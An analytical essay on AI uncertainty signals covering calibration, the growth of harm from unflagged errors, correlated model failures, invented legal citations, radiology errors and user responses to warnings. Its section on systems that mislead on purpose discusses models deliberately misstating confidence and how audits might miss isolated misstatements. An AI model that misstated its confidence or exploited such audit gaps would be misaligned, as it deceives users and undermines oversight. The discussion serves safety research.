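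This method has an advantage over teaching a model when to abstain, because the developer doesn't have to choose one penalty for wrong answers that suits every user. If the model reports 85% confidence, a student might accept the answer while a surgeon might check it first. But the reward requires questions whose answers the developer already knows, so a model can learn how often it is right on trivia or school mathematics and still report unreliable confidence in a treatment plan that nobody can grade.

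Yona and colleagues favour faithful uncertainty, which is easier to check because developers can compare a model's wording with its internal confidence without knowing the right answer. They also argue that it wastes fewer right answers. If a model gives 100 answers at a well-calibrated 60% confidence, withholding them all removes 40 errors but also 60 right answers. Hedging them keeps the right answers available and warns readers that some are wrong.

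Training a model to express its uncertainty accurately is hard, partly because developers usually teach a style of answering with written examples, which stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. An example that answers "I don't know" to a question the model can answer teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a rare name appears, and so appear honest in tests without drawing on its internal state. Yona and colleagues describe early attempts using special prompts, further training and direct adjustment of internal activity as promising, but say the gap between internal and expressed uncertainty has not been closed.

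Training models to confess their errors has so far helped with deliberate violations of safety rules but not with hallucinations. Yona and colleagues argue that this is because a model that breaks a rule on purpose has the information needed to confess, while one that has learned a wrong date doesn't. If they are right, more pressure to be honest will do little for errors made with full internal confidence, though it could still help where the model has some internal sign of doubt and doesn't report it.

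### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, who cite the December 2025 version, call this ranking vague. It is compatible with a penalty of 0.01 for a wrong answer, which means a model should answer if it is at least 1% sure, and with a penalty of 1,000, which means it should answer only if it is at least 99.9% sure.

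*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that graders marked answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or uncertain. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model.) The main measure was correct answers minus incorrect ones, which discourages guessing below 50% confidence. The summary also counts vague or heavily hedged answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty, so a model can't meet the standard by hedging everything.

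Progress between releases has been uneven. Anthropic reports that hallucination "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5 because it abstained less often.

Net scores show whether a model answered and was right, but they don't compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. They also leave out judgements that have no simple answer, such as how original an idea is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. A scientist deciding which idea to spend a year on would rely on that kind of judgement.

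### Systems that mislead on purpose

The overconfidence described so far is a by-product of training. A system might also misstate its confidence deliberately, because someone has told it to or because doing so serves a goal of its own. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, since a system can internally rate an answer as doubtful and still call it certain.

There is some evidence that current models will assert things they have reason to disbelieve. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knows are false when a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) asks it to and it judges the harm to be low. The model is following instructions in these cases, and Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. The finding concerns false claims about the world, not false confidence figures. But "I'm certain of this"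 is also a claim, so a business might be able to make its sales assistant sound sure by instructing it to.

Rewarding a system for stating its confidence honestly offers limited protection if the system has goals of its own. Under the Brier score, a model whose true confidence is p but which states c loses, on average, (c − p)² more than if it had stated p. A model that calls a 60% answer 99% certain loses about 0.15 points. A system that aims only to maximize its score will avoid that loss, but one that aims to get a particular answer accepted may tolerate it, and after training there may be no penalty at all.

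Outside measurement is harder, but not impossible, to fake. Comparing repeated answers reveals uncertainty that a model hides, but not a lie that it repeats every time. Audits work only if the model can't predict which cases the auditors will check. If auditors check a random tenth of cases and recognise every false report they see, a model that misstates its confidence in 20 cases has an 88% chance of being caught. For a single misstatement, the chance is 10%. Audits are therefore much better at catching repeated misstatements than at preventing one irreversible error.

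Self-reports are still useful, but reports of doubt deserve more trust than reports of confidence. A system whose goal is to get its output accepted would gain by exaggerating its certainty and rarely gain by inviting a check, so doubt is still a good reason to look closer. There are exceptions, since a system could raise false alarms to use up reviewers' time or feign ignorance to avoid a task. A stated confidence of 99% justifies skipping a check only if outside evidence supports it, such as the system's record on similar audited cases. If accepting a single lie could cause irreversible harm, even a good record isn't enough, and someone has to check the output itself.

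## How the harm from unflagged errors grows with deployment

An organisation that reliably checks every output has little to fear from a system that overstates its confidence. Most users check far less than that, and they rely on more and more outputs. The expected harm from the errors that get through is

N · e · u · h,

where N is the number of uses, e is the error rate, u is the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and h is the average harm from an uncaught error. Better models reduce e. Wider deployment raises N, and it can raise u and h as well.

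N is the easiest factor to measure. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million by October 2025. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Use by other companies' software grew faster, from 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 to 6 billion by October 2025, and OpenAI has since reported more than 15 billion. Token counts overstate the growth in answers, because newer models write many tokens while reasoning. But some of this text goes straight into other programs without anyone reading it.

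Nobody publishes figures for h, so the claim that it is rising depends on where people now use these systems. CTV News reports that more than two million businesses use OpenAI's models and that, according to the company, people use the technology "more deeply" as they gain confidence in it. Deeper use isn't always more dangerous, but one of the cases below is a murder appeal, where a mistake can do far more harm than one in a birthday poem.

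Better models may or may not offset these effects. In the next example, the rise in uses roughly matches the growth in OpenAI's weekly users since 2023, and the other figures are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 100 million | 1,200 million | × 12 |
| Error rate (e) | 10% | 2% | × 0.2 |
| Share not caught (u) | 40% | 60% | × 1.5 |
| Harm per uncaught error (h) | 1 | 1 | × 1 |
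| Total harm | 4 million | 14.4 million | × 3.6 |

The model errs a fifth as often, but total harm more than triples. The developer would have had to cut the error rate 18-fold, to about 0.56%, to keep total harm level. In general, total harm rises whenever the product of N, u and h grows by a larger factor than e shrinks.

Harm per use is also a sensible measure, and in this example it falls by 70%, so total harm can grow without each user facing more danger. If the AI replaced people who made more mistakes, everyone may be better off. Growth in total harm still makes an uncertainty signal more valuable, because a developer who builds a good one can apply it to every use.

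### Why people may catch a smaller share of errors

A falling error rate can lead people to stop checking. Suppose that checking a case costs a clinic $2 and always catches an error, while a missed error costs it $100. At an error rate of 5%, skipping a check costs $5 on average, so the clinic checks every case and no errors reach patients. If the developer cuts the rate to 1%, skipping a check costs only $1 on average. The clinic then stops checking, and ten errors in every 1,000 cases reach patients.

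The clinic's decision to stop checking is sensible if it bears the full cost of its errors. But if each error also does 400 of harm to patients that the clinic never pays for, an unchecked case costs 5 on average, compared with 2 for checking it, and the clinic should have kept checking. An uncertainty signal can make some of that checking worthwhile for the clinic again. If it flags 100 of the 1,000 cases and these contain eight of the ten errors, checking a flagged case saves the clinic 8 on average and costs it 2.

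People also miss errors that are easy to check, such as false citations. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in invented ones. Yin estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone and calls that figure conservative. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references. Expertise seems to offer little protection. Fortune (2026) reports that experts are no less likely to be fooled in their own field, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a book about AI's effect on reality that contained several invented or misattributed quotations.

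This is good evidence that users often miss errors unaided. It doesn't give a value for u, because nobody counts the invented references that authors notice and delete before submitting a paper. It also can't show whether u is rising, which would take repeated measurements of the same kind of work.

### What average accuracy hides

A high average score can mislead people about which tasks they can safely leave unchecked. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, with the four questions in each family sharing the same logic but differing in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

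The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 right answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Small gaps between models became large under this stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try, but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

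If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 right answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got wrong on only some. Comparing repeated answers could expose many of the occasional failures, but not the consistent ones.

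Most of the wrong answers expressed no uncertainty. An AI judge found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge gave lower figures for all three. Nobody labelled the correct answers for hedging, so it may have been just as common there. Many of the errors would also be hard to spot by eye, since 40% of the wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element.

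Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so error rates on similar everyday tasks should be lower. People also made mistakes, with individual volunteers correctly answering 90.8% of the original questions in each family. All of the top five models could solve at least one question in every family, so a hospital that sees a system succeed on a few test cases may trust it with similar cases on which it fails.

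### When many systems fail together

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to read scans, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure this year. About ten will fail, and the chance that more than 25 do is below one in 10,000. If all of them instead use one model that has a 1% chance of failing everywhere, the expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 hospitals fail together, and otherwise none do.

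Neighbouring hospitals can take the patients when ten hospitals are in trouble, but not when every hospital is. If harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that fail at once, expected harm is about 91 times as high with a shared model as with independent failures. The average of that square is 10,000 with a shared model and about 110 with independent failures (the variance, 9.9, plus 10²).

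A single repair to a shared model fixes a fault everywhere, but somebody has to notice the fault first. Hospitals that use the same model won't find it by comparing results, because their results will all agree. Self-interest may not lead hospitals to avoid this problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared decision rule can look best to every user and still lower overall welfare, because its failures are correlated. The paper studies how far learning methods can overcome the problem.

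Using several copies of a model to check one another helps surprisingly little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model on forecasting questions. If ρ is the correlation, n copies carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten copies that is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. The same correlation would badly weaken a second opinion. If two copies each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independent errors would coincide on 0.25% of questions, but errors with a correlation of 0.68 coincide on about 3.5%. The second copy would expose 30% of the first one's errors instead of 95%.

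Models from different companies share errors as well. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one family of spatial questions. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions produced 11 in total. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites earlier work in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than their separate error rates would predict. Tieman and Markou also tested a remedy on 38 models, forming panels of five whose members produce text in different ways, judged by how little one model's text helps a program compress another's. Under majority vote, these panels gave about one in ten fewer wrong answers than panels of similar ability, a useful gain that still leaves most of the errors in place.

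Some of the evidence for shared errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. But two careful forecasters who each give an event a 20% chance will both be off by 80 percentage points if it happens, even if they share no flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that any finding of "too much" agreement depends on how much agreement researchers expect from independent models and on which models and questions they include.

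Different models can also share overconfidence. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in published psychology experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to differ from human answers in the same experiments, with judgements more confident than people's. If this also happens with medical errors, a hospital that buys a second model as a safeguard may get two confident wrong answers.

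### Invented evidence in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions in cases where AI invented material. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

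The quarterly counts, however, fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and considers invented citations a fairly small problem overall. If lawyers are using AI at least as much as before, their error rate, e, has fallen faster than use has grown, which is the exception to the premise that harm grows with deployment. Harm from this one kind of error may therefore have peaked.

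The decline may be smaller than it appears. The 2026 counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the December estimate. Charlotin seems to have added many older cases later, and the latest quarters may grow in the same way. The database also records only errors that somebody caught. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attributed false quotations to them. When told of the problem, he removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions in place. A judge who looks up such a case will find that it exists, and has to read it to discover the error. Tools that retrieve real documents can still get the law wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such legal research tools.

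One recent case went beyond citations. *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that a defence lawyer used ChatGPT to summarise a trial and filed a brief containing invented witnesses and police testimony. He told the court he had expected "a bulletproof summary". In September 2026 the court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt. His client, who has a life sentence, has a new lawyer, and the appeal is pending.

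Flagging particular sentences could have helped. The lawyer had given ChatGPT a transcript, so a program could have searched it for each witness and marked any it didn't find. General warnings had clearly not been enough, since one of the judges complained that AI hallucinations were in the news every day. But even a specific warning doesn't work on everyone. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do it again, and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

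### Dangerous answers in radiology

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. Without reference material, the models chose one of these options 12.0% of the time. In two thirds of those cases (8.0% of all answers), their confidence was at least 80%, measured by how often repeated answers agreed. The test involved no patients, so it measured dangerous answers and not the injuries they might cause.

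Wind and colleagues then supplied evidence from a system that searches a radiology website in several steps. Average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%. Dangerous errors fell to 10.3%, but the share of answers that were both dangerous and confident stayed at 8.0%. A clinic that sent every answer with less than 80% confidence to a radiologist would have caught a third of the dangerous errors before the improvement and about a fifth afterwards, so the same number would have got through. In the formula, e fell, but u rose enough to cancel the gain.

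This did not happen with every kind of help. Simpler retrieval gave slightly lower accuracy (76.0%) but cut confident dangerous errors to 5.7%. Notes written by clinicians cut them to 1.6%, but the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the notes, so that figure is the best that good evidence can achieve.

Asking several models didn't remove the problem either. All three models in a panel chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. On each of the 15 riskiest questions, between 53% and 97% of the 34 models picked a dangerous answer. A clinic would do better to identify such questions and always have a specialist review them than to rely on agreement between models.

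### Overconfident AI that does alignment research

Uncaught errors matter most where a single one could affect everybody. Some people who study AI risk expect developers to use AI systems to align more capable successors, which means ensuring that the successors pursue the goals people intend. They worry that such a system might sincerely but wrongly report that its method works. Tools for detecting deception would miss this error because the system would not be trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the developers go ahead only when the system is 99% sure that a successor is safe. If the true probability in those cases is 90%, they are accepting a 10% risk, ten times what they intended.

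Critics of this worry reply that an AI capable of such work would notice its own overconfidence and correct it. If a system makes 20 predictions at 90% confidence and that confidence is accurate, about two should fail, and six or more would fail only about 1% of the time. A system whose real success rate is 60% would see about eight failures and could lower its future estimates. People would notice the pattern too, and could train the system to be less overconfident.

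People can correct for an AI system's overconfidence on tasks that produce plenty of results. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated how many mathematical conjectures it would settle, and anyone who knew that could adjust its next set of estimates. But a training method's ability to keep a much more capable system safe may be tested only once, and the result may come too late to act on. Good calibration on mathematics or forecasting might not carry over to predictions about safety. Some critics accept that AI systems could make poor predictions where data is scarce, and dispute only that a dangerous system would be overconfident about everything. The concern holds even if systems are overconfident only where data is scarce.

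Other AI systems could review the research, but if they are copies of the same model, ten of them may be equivalent to only about 1.4 independent reviewers. Accurate reports of doubt could be very valuable here. A system could give developers a reason to stop by reporting that it couldn't tell whether its successor would be safe, provided that they hadn't trained it to suppress such doubts and were willing to listen. This reasoning is about systems that don't exist yet, and no experiment has tested it directly.

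### The objection that safety leads to a worse fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures might make a catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher before she falls. If she gets it, the fall could kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

The argument about AI has four premises:

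1. A serious safety failure will occur, such as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to have reached at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

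Uncertainty signals can lead organisations to deploy AI in riskier uses. In the earlier example where reviewers could check only 150 of 1,000 cases, flags raised the highest acceptable harm per missed error from about 460 to 1,970. Random checks miss 42.5 errors and flagged checks miss ten, so the total harm at each limit is about 19,700. An organisation that always deploys up to the limit would therefore lose the entire safety gain to riskier uses, and each remaining failure would be more than four times as bad.

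The argument doesn't cover many uncertainty signals, though. Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with safety work that lets developers build or release more powerful systems. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments and putting names on hospital medicines, because these don't help anything become more dangerous over time. A flag on a doubtful retinal scan looks similar to these measures.

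Even there, the argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. If catastrophe is only likely, a measure that halves its probability and makes it 50% worse still cuts expected harm by a quarter. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows. They doubt that it can, because safety depends on fallible people and devices, the last steps towards perfection are the hardest, and safety measures would sometimes fail even if they were evenly matched with the danger. These are reasons to expect some failure eventually, but they don't show that a particular measure can't prevent one during the period people are planning for.

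The focus on the first failure is also doubtful. A fall ends a climb, but AI development has continued through many failures. Courts have been dealing with invented citations since 2023, while use of the technology has grown enormously. If small failures don't stop development, withholding safety measures adds a small disaster without preventing the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this reply, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and someone can save only the village. They agree that saving it is right, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. But they question whether AI's later disasters are equally inevitable, since an early one might prompt precautions that prevent them.

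That hope depends on people noticing the early failure, which is less likely when the system doesn't flag its errors. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that people would learn fast enough, and argue that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. But unlike a climber, who starts each attempt from the ground, AI developers start from the most capable system they have already built.

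Unlike chalk, an accurate uncertainty signal sometimes gives people a reason to take less risk. If the share of readings flagged as doubtful jumps after a hospital changes its scanner, the hospital can stop using the system. Without the signal, it would probably carry on. A system that gives no signal can also encourage people to take more risk, by looking safer than it is. The third premise therefore seems most plausible for a signal that performs well in tests and fails in unfamiliar conditions, since people would take more risk because of it and get no warning when they needed one.

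Cappelen and colleagues allow that their argument might not apply to one kind of help. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climb easier, but the climber could also grab them as she fell, so she might be hurt less even if she fell from higher up. An AI system that stops when it is unsure could limit harm in the same way, if it stops early enough. To keep that benefit, developers would have to limit how much power the system gets and keep those limits even as it gets better at signaling uncertainty. For instance, a good record of flagging doubtful scans would not justify letting the same model decide whether its successor is safe.

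## The objection that warnings are ignored

A flag on a doubtful scan prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. A program follows whatever rule its developers wrote for flagged outputs, but people may not. In the formula N · e · (1 − d) · s · a · h, a is the share of flags that users respond to correctly. Sceptics argue that a is so low in practice that the other factors hardly matter.

A doctor may ignore a flag on a scan for several reasons. She may not notice it, because it is a line of grey text under the result. She may notice it but not believe it, because the system was right about her last fifty patients. She may believe it but have a full waiting room and no time to order a second scan. Or she may have seen so many false alarms that she closes such messages without reading them. A larger font would help only if the problem was that she didn't notice the flag.

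Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked, makes it easier to overlook or disbelieve a warning. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Warnings can reduce errors of commission but still cause errors of omission if people stop looking closely at outputs without a warning.

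Alarm fatigue is the habit of dismissing alarms after too many false or trivial ones. *The Digital Doctor* (2015), by the physician Robert Wachter, describes a 2013 case in which a San Francisco hospital gave a 16-year-old 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. A doctor had entered the dose in the wrong unit, and both she and the pharmacist who reviewed the order dismissed the ordering software's overdose alert. The boy had a seizure but survived. The hospital's pharmacists were getting alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 orders a month, and little about this alert showed that it was more serious than the rest.

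### What it costs when people ignore flags

In the 1,000-case example, the system flags 150 cases, including 40 of its 50 errors. A reviewer who checks the flags will find nothing wrong in nearly three out of four flagged cases, so some fatigue is likely.

If users check every flagged case, the total cost is 300 + 10C, where C is the cost of a missed error. If they ignore half the flags at random, they spend 150 on checks, catch 20 errors and miss 30, so the total cost is 150 + 30C. When C is 100, ignoring half the flags raises the total cost from 1,300 to 3,150, which is more than the 2,000 it costs to check every case, flagged or not. Flags are then the best policy only when C is between 7.5 and about 62, rather than between 7.5 and 170.

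If users act on a share a of the flags, again at random, the cost is

300a + (50 − 40a)C.

At C = 40, acting on half the flags still gives half the possible saving. At C = 100, relying on flags is cheaper than checking everything only if users act on more than 81% of them. An organisation with more to lose from each error therefore needs users who act on flags much more reliably before it can depend on flags alone.

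Which flags people ignore depends partly on the reviewer, though. An experienced reviewer may recognise many false alarms at a glance, while one who is confused by the same cases as the system may dismiss real warnings.

| Flagged cases that users check | Errors caught | Cost at C = 40 | Cost at C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 40 | 700 | 1,300 |
| 75, chosen at random | 20 | 1,350 | 3,150 |
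| 75, including all 40 real errors | 40 | 550 | 1,150 |
| 75, including only 10 real errors | 10 | 1,750 | 4,150 |

A high dismissal rate is weak evidence that warnings have failed. A hospital needs to know how many of the dismissed warnings were correct.

Errors of omission can remove the rest of the benefit. Suppose users would notice 20 of the 50 errors without any flags. If the flags lead them to stop checking unflagged output, and they act on a random half of the flags, they still catch only 20.

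### How people treat an answer that comes with no warning

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides recent evidence of overreliance from five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to an AI model that was nearly always wrong, because the researchers had picked details that rarely appear in online text.

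| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI / with AI | Right answers, without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | 36% / 6% | not reported |
| 1b, prepared AI answers on request | 44% / 3% | not reported |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
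| 4, AI answer always shown, no money at stake | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4, AI answer always shown, money at stake | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

"I don't know" answers fell most in Study 1b, from 44% to 3%. Across the pooled groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Since people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, some must have missed questions they would have got right without it. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, people with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

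None of the five experiments tested a warning, so they can't show that people ignore warnings. They are better evidence that users often fail to detect errors on their own, and they indicate how much a warning has to overcome.

That pull weakened a little when errors cost money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In Study 2, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for participants without stakes, and they got more questions right in all three experiments that used stakes. Even so, the figures for Study 4 imply that they lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and about 4 cents without it.

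A doctor has far more than 39 cents at stake, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't know whether larger incentives would close the gap. They also didn't test an AI that is usually right. With such a system, fewer "I don't know" answers might mean people were sensibly using a good source.

### Whether people respond to expressed doubt

An earlier experiment did include warnings. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions, and a fourth group had no AI. For two of the AI groups, half the answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…").

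| | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and improved accuracy. The smaller changes with impersonal hedges could be due to chance.

The AI was right half the time, so rejecting its answers indiscriminately would have left accuracy unchanged. Judging by the figures, people who saw first-person hedges rejected mostly wrong answers. Their agreement with wrong answers fell from roughly two thirds to about half, while their agreement with right answers barely changed.

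Participants can't have used the hedges to tell which answers to reject, because the researchers had placed the hedges at random. Extra checking is a more likely explanation. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Their accuracy was about the same on both (76% and 74%), which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general. They still did no better than people who had no AI.

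Strongly worded doubt can have a much larger effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on only 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users.

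A good track record may make people discount a warning. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, had 1,224 people predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. After making 20 predictions with a model's help, people learned that it had been right 55% or 95% of the time, depending on their group. They then made 20 more.

In this second round, people shown high confidence scores thought the model was more likely to be right than people shown low scores, by 0.56 standard deviations. But the scores had no detectable effect on how often people accepted the model's predictions. Having observed higher accuracy raised agreement by 0.35 standard deviations and, in cases where people had first disagreed with the model, raised the rate of switching to its answer by 0.75.

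This fits the worry about the doctor whose system was right about her last fifty patients. However, each participant saw either only high confidence scores (0.8 to 1) or only lower ones (0.5 to 0.8). The experiment therefore tested whether people rely less on a model that always reports lower confidence, which is closer to a standing disclaimer than to a flag on one doubtful case.

A much larger experiment found a similar pattern in people's opinions. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some with confidence labels or sources. These slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That matters less for warnings, which have to work before people know whether an answer is right.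 The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether people would have checked the answers.

In the same project, a survey of 1,000 US users found that most verify chatbot answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources. One of eight other users interviewed said a confidence rating could indicate "how much research I should put in myself". Interviewees also mentioned that checking sources takes effort, so people can believe a warning and still not act on it.

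*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from everyday use, then narrowed these to the 368,644 in which the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of these, the user checked the answer, for example by asking for a source, or challenged it. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after answers with uncertain wording as after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. If ten users normally check an answer for every 70 who accept it, about 11 would check an answer with uncertain wording for every 70 who accept it.

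The difference is small, and the hedges may not have caused it. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, where people would query the answers anyway. The study could also have missed much of the effect, because it counted users as having accepted an answer if they looked it up elsewhere and then continued the conversation. Hedging phrases were also often too common to be much of a warning, appearing in 62% of replies from the chatbot Grok.

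In most of these studies the warning was part of the answer or next to it, so they provide little evidence about flags that people never notice. But they do count against the claim that people always ignore expressed doubt. The effects range from almost nothing to very large, so a warning's effect should be measured for each system and group of users.

### When people heed a warning but decide no better

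People can also respond sensibly to a warning and gain nothing. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw how often the AI was right on similar cases.

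These well-calibrated scores changed behaviour in the right direction. People who saw them used the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who saw no scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level. But the scores didn't make the final decisions more accurate, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Even where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were less accurate than it was, so replacing its prediction with their own didn't help.

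The experiment was small, with nine non-experts in each of its eight groups. Still, it suggests that a warning in any setting helps only if the person who receives it has something the system lacks, such as specialist knowledge, another test or more time. A tired junior doctor asked to check a scan the system is unsure about may make the same mistake as the system.

More recent work has also found changes in behaviour without better decisions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. The researchers displayed uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of reasoning or for individual words, and none of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to disagree with the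 AI. (Highlighting individual words even increased agreement.)

With the step-by-step display, people also checked less for themselves through web searches and links. They seem to have treated the uncertainty scores as a substitute for looking things up. That is dangerous when the scores are unreliable, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with reliable scores because they wanted to reflect how current models behave.

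*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with images. When a model gave low confidence to its errors on kinds of image it hadn't been trained to classify, people thought better of how it worked, but they also decided faster and did worse at the task. The low confidence on those errors may have led people to trust the model in cases where they shouldn't have.

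The puzzle task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* provides the clearest evidence that the quality of the signal matters. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves by an AI partner whose board most of them couldn't see. With only the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. When the researchers added precise descriptions of the chosen pieces and hedged only the moves they knew to be wrong, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones.

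No real system can identify exactly which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty estimates, which had an AUROC of about 0.55, people still deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions. People were willing to act on the signal, so the main problem in that version was its accuracy. Better estimates of uncertainty could therefore raise a as well as s, the share of hidden errors that the system flags. The result is also a reason not to judge a display by how many people obey it.

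### Ways to make warnings harder to ignore

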